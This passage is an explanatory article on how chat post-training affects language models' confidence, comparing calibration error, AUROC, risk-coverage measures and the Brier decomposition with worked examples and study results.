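# Calibration error and discrimination in base and chat language models

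## How chat training changes a language model's confidence

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because its training text includes documents of both kinds.

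Developers train a base model further so that it reliably answers questions. This is called post-training, and it produces a chat model (many are labelled "instruct"). Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers. The next step is preference optimisation, which raises the probability of responses that people preferred to an alternative, or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and the training strengthens those that earn a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human judgements of which response is better. Chat models also learn a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's own.

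Post-training makes language models far more usable and often a little more accurate, but it also tends to push their probabilities too high. A chat model may give 95% to each of a set of answers of which only 75% are right, while its base model gave probabilities much closer to the actual accuracy. The chat model's probabilities may be too extreme but still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, in which case rescaling them afterwards could correct the error. Post-training may also have made the probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling cannot fix.

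### From logits to confidence

Suppose a test asks which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun, and offers A, Venus; B, Mars; C, Mercury; D, Earth. The prompt ends with "Answer:". The model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, but only the four letters matter here. Say that their logits are 1 for A, 0 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. A logit can have any size and can be negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion:

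$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $e$ is about 2.718. Raising $e$ to each logit gives 2.72, 1, 20.09 and 2.72, which add up to 26.52. Dividing each by that sum gives 10% for A, 4% for B, 76% for C and 10% for D. The model's answer is C, and its confidence is the largest of the four probabilities, 76%.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding the same amount to all four has no effect. Larger differences make the probabilities more extreme. Doubling the original logits to 2, 0, 6 and 2 raises the probability of C to 96% without changing the ranking of the options.

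Calibration can only be measured over many answers. Of 200 answers given with 76% confidence, a calibrated model gets about 152 right. A model that gets only 120 right is overconfident. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The gap counts equally in both directions, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

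*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of a model's confidence: its output probabilities, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The paper stresses that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model with well-calibrated probabilities can state badly calibrated percentages, and the reverse. Below, "confidence" means the output probability unless otherwise stated.

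### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

The contrast between base and chat models first drew attention through a side experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath and colleagues mainly tested base models from the AI company Anthropic, in four sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The tests were the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collaborative test collection; MMLU, an exam-style set covering 57 subjects; and three smaller sets. The largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a reasoning test that language models find hard. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

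The result depended on the model seeing the lettered options before it answered. Without them, its probability would spread over many ways of saying the same thing ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), so the probability of any one wording would understate the probability of the answer. Just replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. So this evidence supports the common claim that base models are calibrated, but only for large base models on lettered multiple-choice questions.

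Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined a chat model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration was very poor on all three tests they plotted. They were not surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. They reported that dividing the logits by a single fitted number corrected most of the error, but warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause calibration errors that this method could not correct.

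The best-known illustration of the contrast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report plots GPT-4's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after RLHF fine-tuning, with the base model trained only to predict the next token. Each plot groups the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D and compares them with how often those options were correct. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

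In the same report, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions from the professional and academic exams that OpenAI used. Post-training had changed the probabilities the model gave its answers but left the model about as accurate as before. This is consistent with a change in the scale of those probabilities but does not establish one, because two models can be right equally often and still differ in how well their confidence picks out the wrong answers. OpenAI published no details of the training method or data, so nobody outside the company could tell which part of post-training was responsible.

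### The gap in newer models

Developers did not keep reporting calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no measurement of calibration. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The current evidence therefore comes mainly from outside researchers, who study models whose base and chat versions can both be downloaded.

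Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the cleanest such comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six matched pairs, each a base model and the chat model made from it, on the same MMLU questions. They ran each chat model twice, once with the plain prompt given to the base model and once inside its chat template. This separates the effect of the training from the effect of the format, which earlier comparisons had mixed together.

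| Matched pair | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat with plain prompt | ECE, chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
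| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, overall, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1, and the template added another 2.74 points of ECE. Mean ECE roughly tripled with the plain prompt and rose to about three and a half times its base value with the template. ECE rose in all six pairs, and within each family it rose more for the smaller model. With the template, the rise ranged from five points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma.

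The paper describes an ECE computed over all four options of each question, but the published values look too large for that and make most sense as measurements of confidence in the chosen answer. The smaller Gemma chat model is right 58% of the time. If it put all its probability on one letter every time, its ECE over all four options would be 0.21, half the published 0.421. The published figure is close to the model's error rate of 41.9%, which would be the ECE for chosen answers if the model were almost certain of each one. The larger Gemma shows the same match, with an ECE of 0.245 and an error rate of 25.5%.

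The overconfidence also appears in measures other than the letter probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option to the models as a proposed answer and measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". In all 18 comparisons, the chat model in its template had a higher ECE than its base model. When confidence was the probability of "true", the mean ECE was 0.096 for the base models and 0.288 for the chat models.

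The researchers then varied who appeared to have given an answer by placing identical answers in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. The probability of "true" averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, whether or not it was right. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary chat model, it was 7.6 points higher. Some of the overconfidence that users see therefore comes from the conversational format, though the plain-prompt results in the table indicate that most of it comes from the training.

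Some stages of post-training seem to harm calibration more than others. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Mistral 7B, a version of it fine-tuned on example answers, and that version after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preference-optimised model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, which rewards accurate probabilities in fine-tuning on examples but not in preference optimisation.

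An experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also suggests that training after the base stage does not always damage calibration. It started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on one set of data by three different methods. Fine-tuning on examples reduced the average ECE to 0.034. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the test, so 0.034 is a favourable figure.

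### Exceptions in intent classification

A second comparison from 2026 found that instruction tuning did not consistently worsen calibration. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, studied a task from voice assistants and customer service, in which a model must match a request such as "set an alarm for 7am" to one of a fixed list of commands. They measured calibration on 500 requests from MASSIVE, a voice-assistant data set with 60 possible commands. The instruction-tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model in five of eight matched pairs, and a lower one in the other three.

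| Matched pair | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.4% | 34.2% | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.6% | 58.0% | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.2% | 65.0% | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 62.4% | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 29.6% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.4% | 43.8% | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 64.2% | 0.396 | 0.329 |
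| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.0% | 62.2% | 0.171 | 0.249 |

The gains and losses in ECE nearly cancel, with a mean of 0.209 for the base models and 0.211 for the chat models. The three improvements are not simply due to better answers, since accuracy fell in two of those cases.

Differences in measurement must explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, especially how each obtained confidence. Ganesh and colleagues tested older and mostly smaller models, but the results also disagree for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which appears in both studies. After chat training, its ECE on MMLU rose from 0.066 to 0.118 with the plain prompt and to 0.167 with the template, while its ECE on the voice-assistant requests fell from 0.396 to 0.329.

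On MMLU the model answers with one letter, and the prompt lists the options next to their letters. Kadavath and colleagues had found that base models did best in this format. In the intent study the model writes out the name of the command, and its confidence is the probability of the whole name, calculated as the product of its tokens' probabilities. A longer name tends to get a lower figure just because of its length. The model can also assign some probability to other wordings or capitalizations, which leaves less for the name it writes. Ganesh and colleagues call the result an approximate proxy for confidence, and they restricted the analysis to MASSIVE because its short command names are least affected by the problem.

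A base model measured in this way can easily look underconfident, and the base Llama must be underconfident on at least some of the requests. It is right on 68.8% of them, so its ECE would be 0.312 if it were completely certain of every answer. Overconfidence alone cannot produce a higher ECE than that, and the model's actual ECE is 0.396. If post-training pushes probability towards the option that a model already favours, it will bring an underconfident model closer to calibration and make a calibrated one overconfident. The same change would then raise ECE on MMLU and lower it on MASSIVE. This is an inference, since the published table gives the size of each model's error without its direction, but it accounts for the Llama result without assuming that post-training affected the model differently in the two tests.

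The exceptions therefore do little to weaken the finding on lettered multiple-choice questions, where the rise appears in all six recent pairs. But they are a reason not to use ECE to measure how much a model has lost. Ganesh and colleagues recorded their lowest ECE, 0.032, for Pythia 1.4B, a small base model that gets 3% of the requests right and assigns correspondingly low probabilities to its answers.

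The smaller Gemma chat model seems to assign a probability close to 100% to nearly all its answers on MMLU, and about four in ten are wrong. Perhaps most right answers are at 99.99% and most wrong ones at 99%. Chat training would then have preserved their ranking within a very narrow range, which a correction could widen. Or right and wrong answers may be mixed together near 100%, and the correction could not separate them. ECE would be practically the same in both cases.

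There is some reason to worry that chat models lose information about which answers are correct. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the confidence that models gave on request, they saw no clear separation between correct and incorrect answers, although their plot pools all six chat models and includes options that the models would not have chosen. Ganesh and colleagues did not test whether withholding low-confidence answers would raise accuracy. To find out whether a chat model has lost information or only changed the scale of its confidence, researchers need a measure of how it ranks answers by confidence that ignores the size of the probabilities.

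## What calibration error and discrimination each measure

A hypothetical test shows how a chat model can become overconfident with or without losing information. A base model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right. Its overall accuracy is 75%, and its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels.

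Suppose developers make two chat models from the base model. Both choose the same answers as the base model, so both are also right 75% of the time, but their confidence has changed. Chat model A's confidence is 0.90 where the base model's was 0.6, and 0.99 where the base model's was 0.9. Chat model B's confidence is 0.95 for every answer. Both are badly overconfident, but A's confidence is still higher for the 50 more reliable answers, while B's is the same for all 100.

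### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the right answer and $\hat{P}$ is the model's confidence. Researchers cannot check this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a test may contain only one answer with a confidence of 0.8137. ECE therefore relies on groups of answers, or bins. The usual method divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, often ten, and computes

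$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers in the test, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of answers in its bin.

Both gaps are zero for the base model, so its ECE is 0. For chat model A, half the answers have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.30. The other half have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.90, a gap of 0.09. Its ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.195. Chat model B has only one gap, between a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75, so its ECE is 0.20. Judged by ECE alone, the two chat models appear to have suffered almost the same damage.

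Researchers often plot the bins in a reliability diagram, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model A would have two points below the diagonal, at accuracies of 60% and 90%, and model B would have a single point at 75%. The diagram shows that one group of A's answers is more reliable than the other, information that is lost when the gaps are averaged into a single number.

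### AUROC

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random from the test. AUROC is the probability that the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The base model has 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 of them (45 right answers at 0.9, each paired with 20 wrong answers at 0.6). The two are tied in 825 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 150. Counting each tie as half gives 1,312.5 out of 1,875, or 0.70.

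Chat model A also has an AUROC of 0.70, because its confidence levels are different but the order within each pair is the same as before. Every pair is a tie in chat model B, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for confidence assigned at random.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". As someone accepts answers in order of confidence, starting with the highest, the curve plots the share of all right answers accepted against the share of all wrong answers accepted. For the base model, accepting only the answers with confidence 0.9 keeps 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The area under the curve through that point is again 0.70.

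Anyone who knows the real accuracy at each confidence level can correct both chat models. Replacing model A's 0.90 with 0.60 and its 0.99 with 0.90 restores the base model's confidence exactly. For model B, the correction replaces 0.95 with 0.75. Both models then have an ECE of zero, but B's AUROC is still 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify the 25 wrong answers. A low ECE after correction therefore doesn't prove that post-training preserved information about which answers are wrong. For this reason, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in reasoning models, reports AUROC alongside ECE.

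In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 matched pairs of language models could tell true statements from false ones in eight languages. They calculated how probable each statement was under a prompt for factual statements and under a prompt for non-factual ones, and converted the difference into a confidence that the statement was true. ECE was lowest in Hindi (0.060) and Thai (0.064), compared with 0.158 in English. But AUROC was only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai, compared with 0.78 in English. Srey and colleagues think the low ECE is partly due to the models' confidence staying within a narrow range. About half the test statements were true, so a model that gave every statement a probability near one half would have a low ECE even if it couldn't tell true statements from false ones.

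The same study shows how ECE alone could mislead someone who wanted to know what post-training does. Average ECE was 0.140 for the base models with a plain prompt and 0.088 for the chat models in their template, so the chat models were better calibrated by this measure. But average AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.652, which means the chat models' confidence was worse at separating true statements from false ones. The researchers supplied these statements, and a model's confidence in its own answers may behave differently.

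### Selective prediction

Users often need to decide which answers to trust. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

With no threshold, the base model has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 25%. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers only the 50 questions on which its confidence is 0.9. Coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 10%.

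If a developer replaced the base model with chat model A and kept the threshold of 0.8, all 100 answers would pass, and 25% of them would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would restore the earlier 50% coverage and 10% risk, so the developer would only have to find the new threshold. With chat model B, any threshold would let through either all the answers or none.

A risk-coverage curve shows selective risk at every level of coverage, from the single most confident answer to the whole test. The area under the curve, called AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If answers with equal confidence are ordered randomly, the base model's risk stays at 10% until coverage reaches 50%, then rises to 25% at full coverage, which gives an area of 0.146. Chat model A has the same curve. Model B's curve is flat at 25%, so its area is 0.25. A model with the same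 accuracy and a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.034 rather than zero, because coverage above 75% necessarily includes wrong answers.

When two models have the same accuracy, AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve usually rank them the same way. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that, for such models, one model's curve is better throughout on the ROC plot exactly when it is better throughout on the risk-coverage plot.

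AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve can rank two models in opposite orders when their accuracy differs. Suppose another chat model keeps the base model's confidence levels but gets ten more of the low-confidence questions wrong. This model is worse, with an accuracy of 65% and no advantage at any threshold. Yet AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.77, because the ten new errors are all at the lower confidence level, while most of the right answers are at the higher one. The area under the risk-coverage curve rises from 0.146 to 0.177, correctly showing a decline, since a higher area is worse.

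Ding and colleagues demonstrated this with a real image classifier and a test of 10,000 images. They counted 300 of its least confident correct predictions as errors and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, while AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. The area under the risk-coverage curve grew by more than a third. They concluded that only this area gives a reliable comparison between different models. Comparisons of matched base and chat models can have the same problem, since post-training usually changes accuracy.

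However, AURC can also rank two models in the wrong order. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the second most confident answer is wrong, selective risk jumps to 50% and falls only after many more answers are included. In one of their examples, with 20 predictions, AURC improved even though both accuracy and AUROC got worse. AURC also ranked the worse of two methods higher on a standard image test, because the better method had a few errors among its most confident predictions. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or incorrectly labelled.

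Traub and colleagues propose counting accepted errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstained. They call the area under the resulting curve AUGRC, and it depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

The second term is the AUGRC that would remain with a perfect ranking, and the first is the amount an imperfect ranking adds. In the 100-question example, AUGRC is 0.0875 for the base model and chat model A, and 0.125 for chat model B. Improving either accuracy or AUROC always improves AUGRC. A reader can compare two models by AUGRC if a study reports the accuracy and AUROC of each.

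None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error does. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even if one makes its most confident errors on the questions where errors do the most harm. This matters when choosing a system to use, but less when testing whether post-training destroyed information. AUROC is the more direct measure for that test, as long as accuracy is reported with it.

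### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The score comes from weather forecasting. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits it into three parts.

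Group the answers by their exact confidence. Let $P_k$ be the confidence in group $k$, $n_k$ the number of answers in it, $a_k$ the share of them that is right, and $\bar{a}$ the accuracy over all $N$ answers. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1 - \bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

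Reliability is a calibration error, like ECE but with squared gaps, so a high value means poor calibration despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, so it is zero if confidence carries no information. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for all three models.

The base model's reliability term is 0. The accuracy in each of its two groups differs from the overall accuracy of 75% by 15 percentage points, so its resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225, and its Brier score is 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.165. Chat model A has the same resolution, but its gaps of 0.30 and 0.09 add a reliability term of 0.049, which raises its Brier score to 0.214. Chat model B's resolution is 0 and its reliability term is 0.2² = 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.2275.

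| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |
| Chat model A | 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.195 | 0.70 | 0.146 | 0.049 | 0.0225 | 0.214 |
| Chat model B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| A after correction | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |
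| B after correction | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |

Stefan Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the reliability term equals the improvement in the score when each confidence level is replaced with the actual accuracy at that level. This recalibration returns Model A to the base model's score, but Model B only reaches 0.1875, which is the score for giving every answer a confidence of 75%, the model's overall accuracy.

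Model A is the better of the two models, but it has the larger reliability term, which measures correctable error. A researcher who ranked them by that term alone would get the order wrong.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the same split to every "proper" score, meaning one that forecasters cannot expect to improve by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The paper also shows that better-informed forecasts have higher resolution, using a precise definition of "better informed". In the example, B has lost information that A keeps, because anyone can turn A's confidence into B's by replacing both levels with 0.95, but nobody can recover A's two levels from B's single one.

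In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) applied the split to a chat model. GPT-4 gave probabilities for 5,000 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. Events that it gave a 20% chance happened about 35 to 40% of the time, so it was overconfident. Its Brier score was better for politics than for science, mostly because its calibration was better. Its resolution was only slightly higher for politics. Someone who saw only the Brier scores would have thought GPT-4 was much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones in politics than in science.

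### Errors from bins and mixed subjects

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives the less reliable 50 answers in the example a confidence of 0.72 and the more reliable 50 a confidence of 0.78. With ten bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins. The less reliable group is overconfident by 0.12 and the more reliable group is underconfident by 0.12, so ECE is 0.12. Swapping the two confidence levels would reverse the ranking and reduce AUROC to 0.30, but ECE with ten bins would still be zero.

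In an image classifier tested by Ding and colleagues, average confidence differed from accuracy by only 2.15 percentage points among predictions with a confidence between 0.9 and 1. But only half of the predictions between 0.90 and 0.91 were right. The average hid this because most of the predictions in the bin were above 0.98 and well calibrated. Many of chat models' answers also fall in the top bin, so the bins are widest, relative to the differences that matter, where most of the answers are. Ding and colleagues recommend bins that adapt to the distribution of confidence.

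Narrow bins, however, contain fewer answers, so chance affects the accuracy in each one more. Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly 30 right out of 50 at a confidence of 0.6. ECE adds up the size of every gap regardless of direction, so chance gaps do not cancel between bins. If the base model in the example took many tests of 100 questions, its ECE would average about 0.04, although its true calibration error is zero. Small differences in ECE on small tests are therefore weak evidence of real differences in calibration.

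The Brier split has the same weakness whenever researchers group different confidence values into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) showed this in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, using 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. Reliability and resolution both grew as they used more bins. With few bins, the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the actual score. The split is exact in the 100-question example only because each model uses one or two confidence levels. A real language model produces a different value for almost every question.

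AUROC needs no bins, but it depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose the 50 answers with 0.9 confidence are all about geography and the 50 with 0.6 confidence are all about law. The base model's confidence is then constant within each subject, so its AUROC is 0.5 in each. The 0.70 for the whole test comes entirely from the difference between the subjects. Someone who had never seen the model's answers could get the same AUROC by assigning 0.9 to every geography question and 0.6 to every law question.

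A larger difference in accuracy between subjects produces a higher AUROC. If a model is right 95% of the time in one subject and 40% in another, with equal numbers of questions, a single confidence level for each subject gives an AUROC of 0.81. MMLU has 57 subjects, so accuracy can differ widely between them.

Finlay and colleagues draw a related distinction between the chance that a model will solve a question and the chance that a particular answer is right. They asked reasoning models to estimate the first before thinking and the second after answering. A confidence estimate that depends only on the question is useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but it cannot separate right from wrong answers when a model answers the same question several times. Calculating AUROC within each subject, or among several answers to the same question, shows how much of the overall AUROC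 comes from recognising difficulty.

### The recoverability argument

The optimistic view of post-training is that real chat models resemble A. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, express the central idea when they write that RLHF worsens calibration although the models retain well-calibrated internal judgements. Kadavath and colleagues' early finding, that dividing the logits by one number corrected most of the error in their chat model, points the same way. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

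1. Post-training mainly sharpens a model's probabilities, pushing them towards the option that the model already favours.
2. The ranking of right and wrong answers by confidence therefore survives.
3. The distortion can be undone where the model is used.
4. A surviving ranking is self-knowledge: the model has information about whether its own answers are right.

Sharpening preserves a model's ranking of its answers when it keeps their confidences in the same order. In the example, post-training preserved model A's ranking because it changed every confidence of 0.6 to 0.90 and every 0.9 to 0.99. If it had raised some of the less reliable answers to 0.99 and left some of the more reliable ones at 0.90, the model would have been sharper but its ranking would have been worse. The ranking might also survive for some reason other than sharpening, so AUROC has to be measured directly in base and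 chat models.

A correction can fail even if the ranking is intact. Correcting model A requires measuring its accuracy on questions with known answers, where it is right 60% of the time at 0.90 confidence and 90% of the time at 0.99. If users then ask harder questions, on which those rates fall to 40% and 70%, the corrected model will be overconfident by 20 percentage points at both levels, even though its higher-confidence answers will still be more likely to be correct.

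None of the measurements is enough to establish the claim about self-knowledge. The person who wrote one number next to every geography question and another next to every law question achieved the same AUROC as the base model without knowing anything about the model's answers. A chat model that inherited such a ranking from its base model would have preserved information about subjects, but it might have no information about which of its answers in either subject were wrong.

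## When higher confidence preserves the ranking of answers

The first premise of the recoverability argument is that post-training mainly sharpens a model's probabilities. Sharpening means raising the probability of every option to the same power $\alpha > 1$, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1.

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

This is the same as multiplying every logit by $\alpha$. Doubling the logits in the question about the planets, which raised the probability of Mercury from 76% to 96%, squared the probabilities. The most probable option always remains the most probable, so a model that answers with its top option gives the same answers and keeps the same accuracy. However, AUROC depends on how confidence ranks across questions, and sharpening can change that ranking.

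### Two options and three

With two options, sharpening multiplies the log-odds of a model's confidence $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $\alpha$. For example, squaring ($\alpha = 2$) raises a confidence of 0.6 to 0.69 and a confidence of 0.9 to 0.99. Because log-odds rise whenever $p$ rises, sharpening by any power keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change.

With three or more options, raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1 can change the ranking of answers by confidence. If a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those of another 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, it is more confident in its answer to the first. After squaring and rescaling, its confidence is 0.51 on the first question and 0.57 on the second. With a power of 10, it is 0.55 on the first and 0.99 on the second.

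The reason is that sharpened confidence depends on how far the top option is ahead of each of the others:

$$p_1' = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j>1} (p_j/p_1)^{\alpha}}$$

On the first question, the runner-up has 98% of the top option's probability, so raising both to a moderate power hardly separates them. On the second, the other two options each have only 61% of the top option's probability, so their probabilities shrink quickly as the power increases. The new ranking may be better or worse than the old one. If a close runner-up is a stronger sign of error than a low top probability, sharpening will raise AUROC.

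This reordering was small in the one recent test that measured it directly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) applied temperature scaling, the same operation in reverse, to 554 decisions by the chat model GPT-4.1. The fitted temperature of 16.5 cut mean confidence from 0.97 to 0.53. AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pure sharpening loses no information as long as the probabilities of all the options are available. Raising them to the power $1/\alpha$ and renormalizing restores the base model's probabilities exactly, including the original order of the two questions above. The top probabilities alone, 0.51 and 0.57, are not enough to do this, because the calculation also depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other options.

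Rounding can cause a more serious loss. Suppose all 100 questions in the earlier test have two options, and a power of 20 sharpens the base model's confidences of 0.6 and 0.9. The first becomes 0.9997, and the second differs from 1 only in the twentieth decimal place. Rounded to three decimals, both are 1.000. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is then a tie, and AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.5, although the logits still perfectly separate the answers that had 0.6 confidence from those that had 0.9. Number formats can also cause this rounding. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has no value between 0.9961 and 1. If a chat model has a poor AUROC and nearly all its confidences are close to 1, a researcher therefore needs to check the logits before concluding that the model has lost discrimination.

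### Why base models are calibrated

During pre-training, the penalty at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is the log loss, or cross-entropy. The table covers a large group of two-option questions on which the model's favoured option is right 60% of the time. It gives the log loss for three levels of confidence in that option. The last column gives the average reward if the model instead picks its answers at random according to its probabilities and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

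| Confidence in the favoured option | Average log loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

Log loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. If a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly, it could reduce its loss just by lowering its confidence to 60%.

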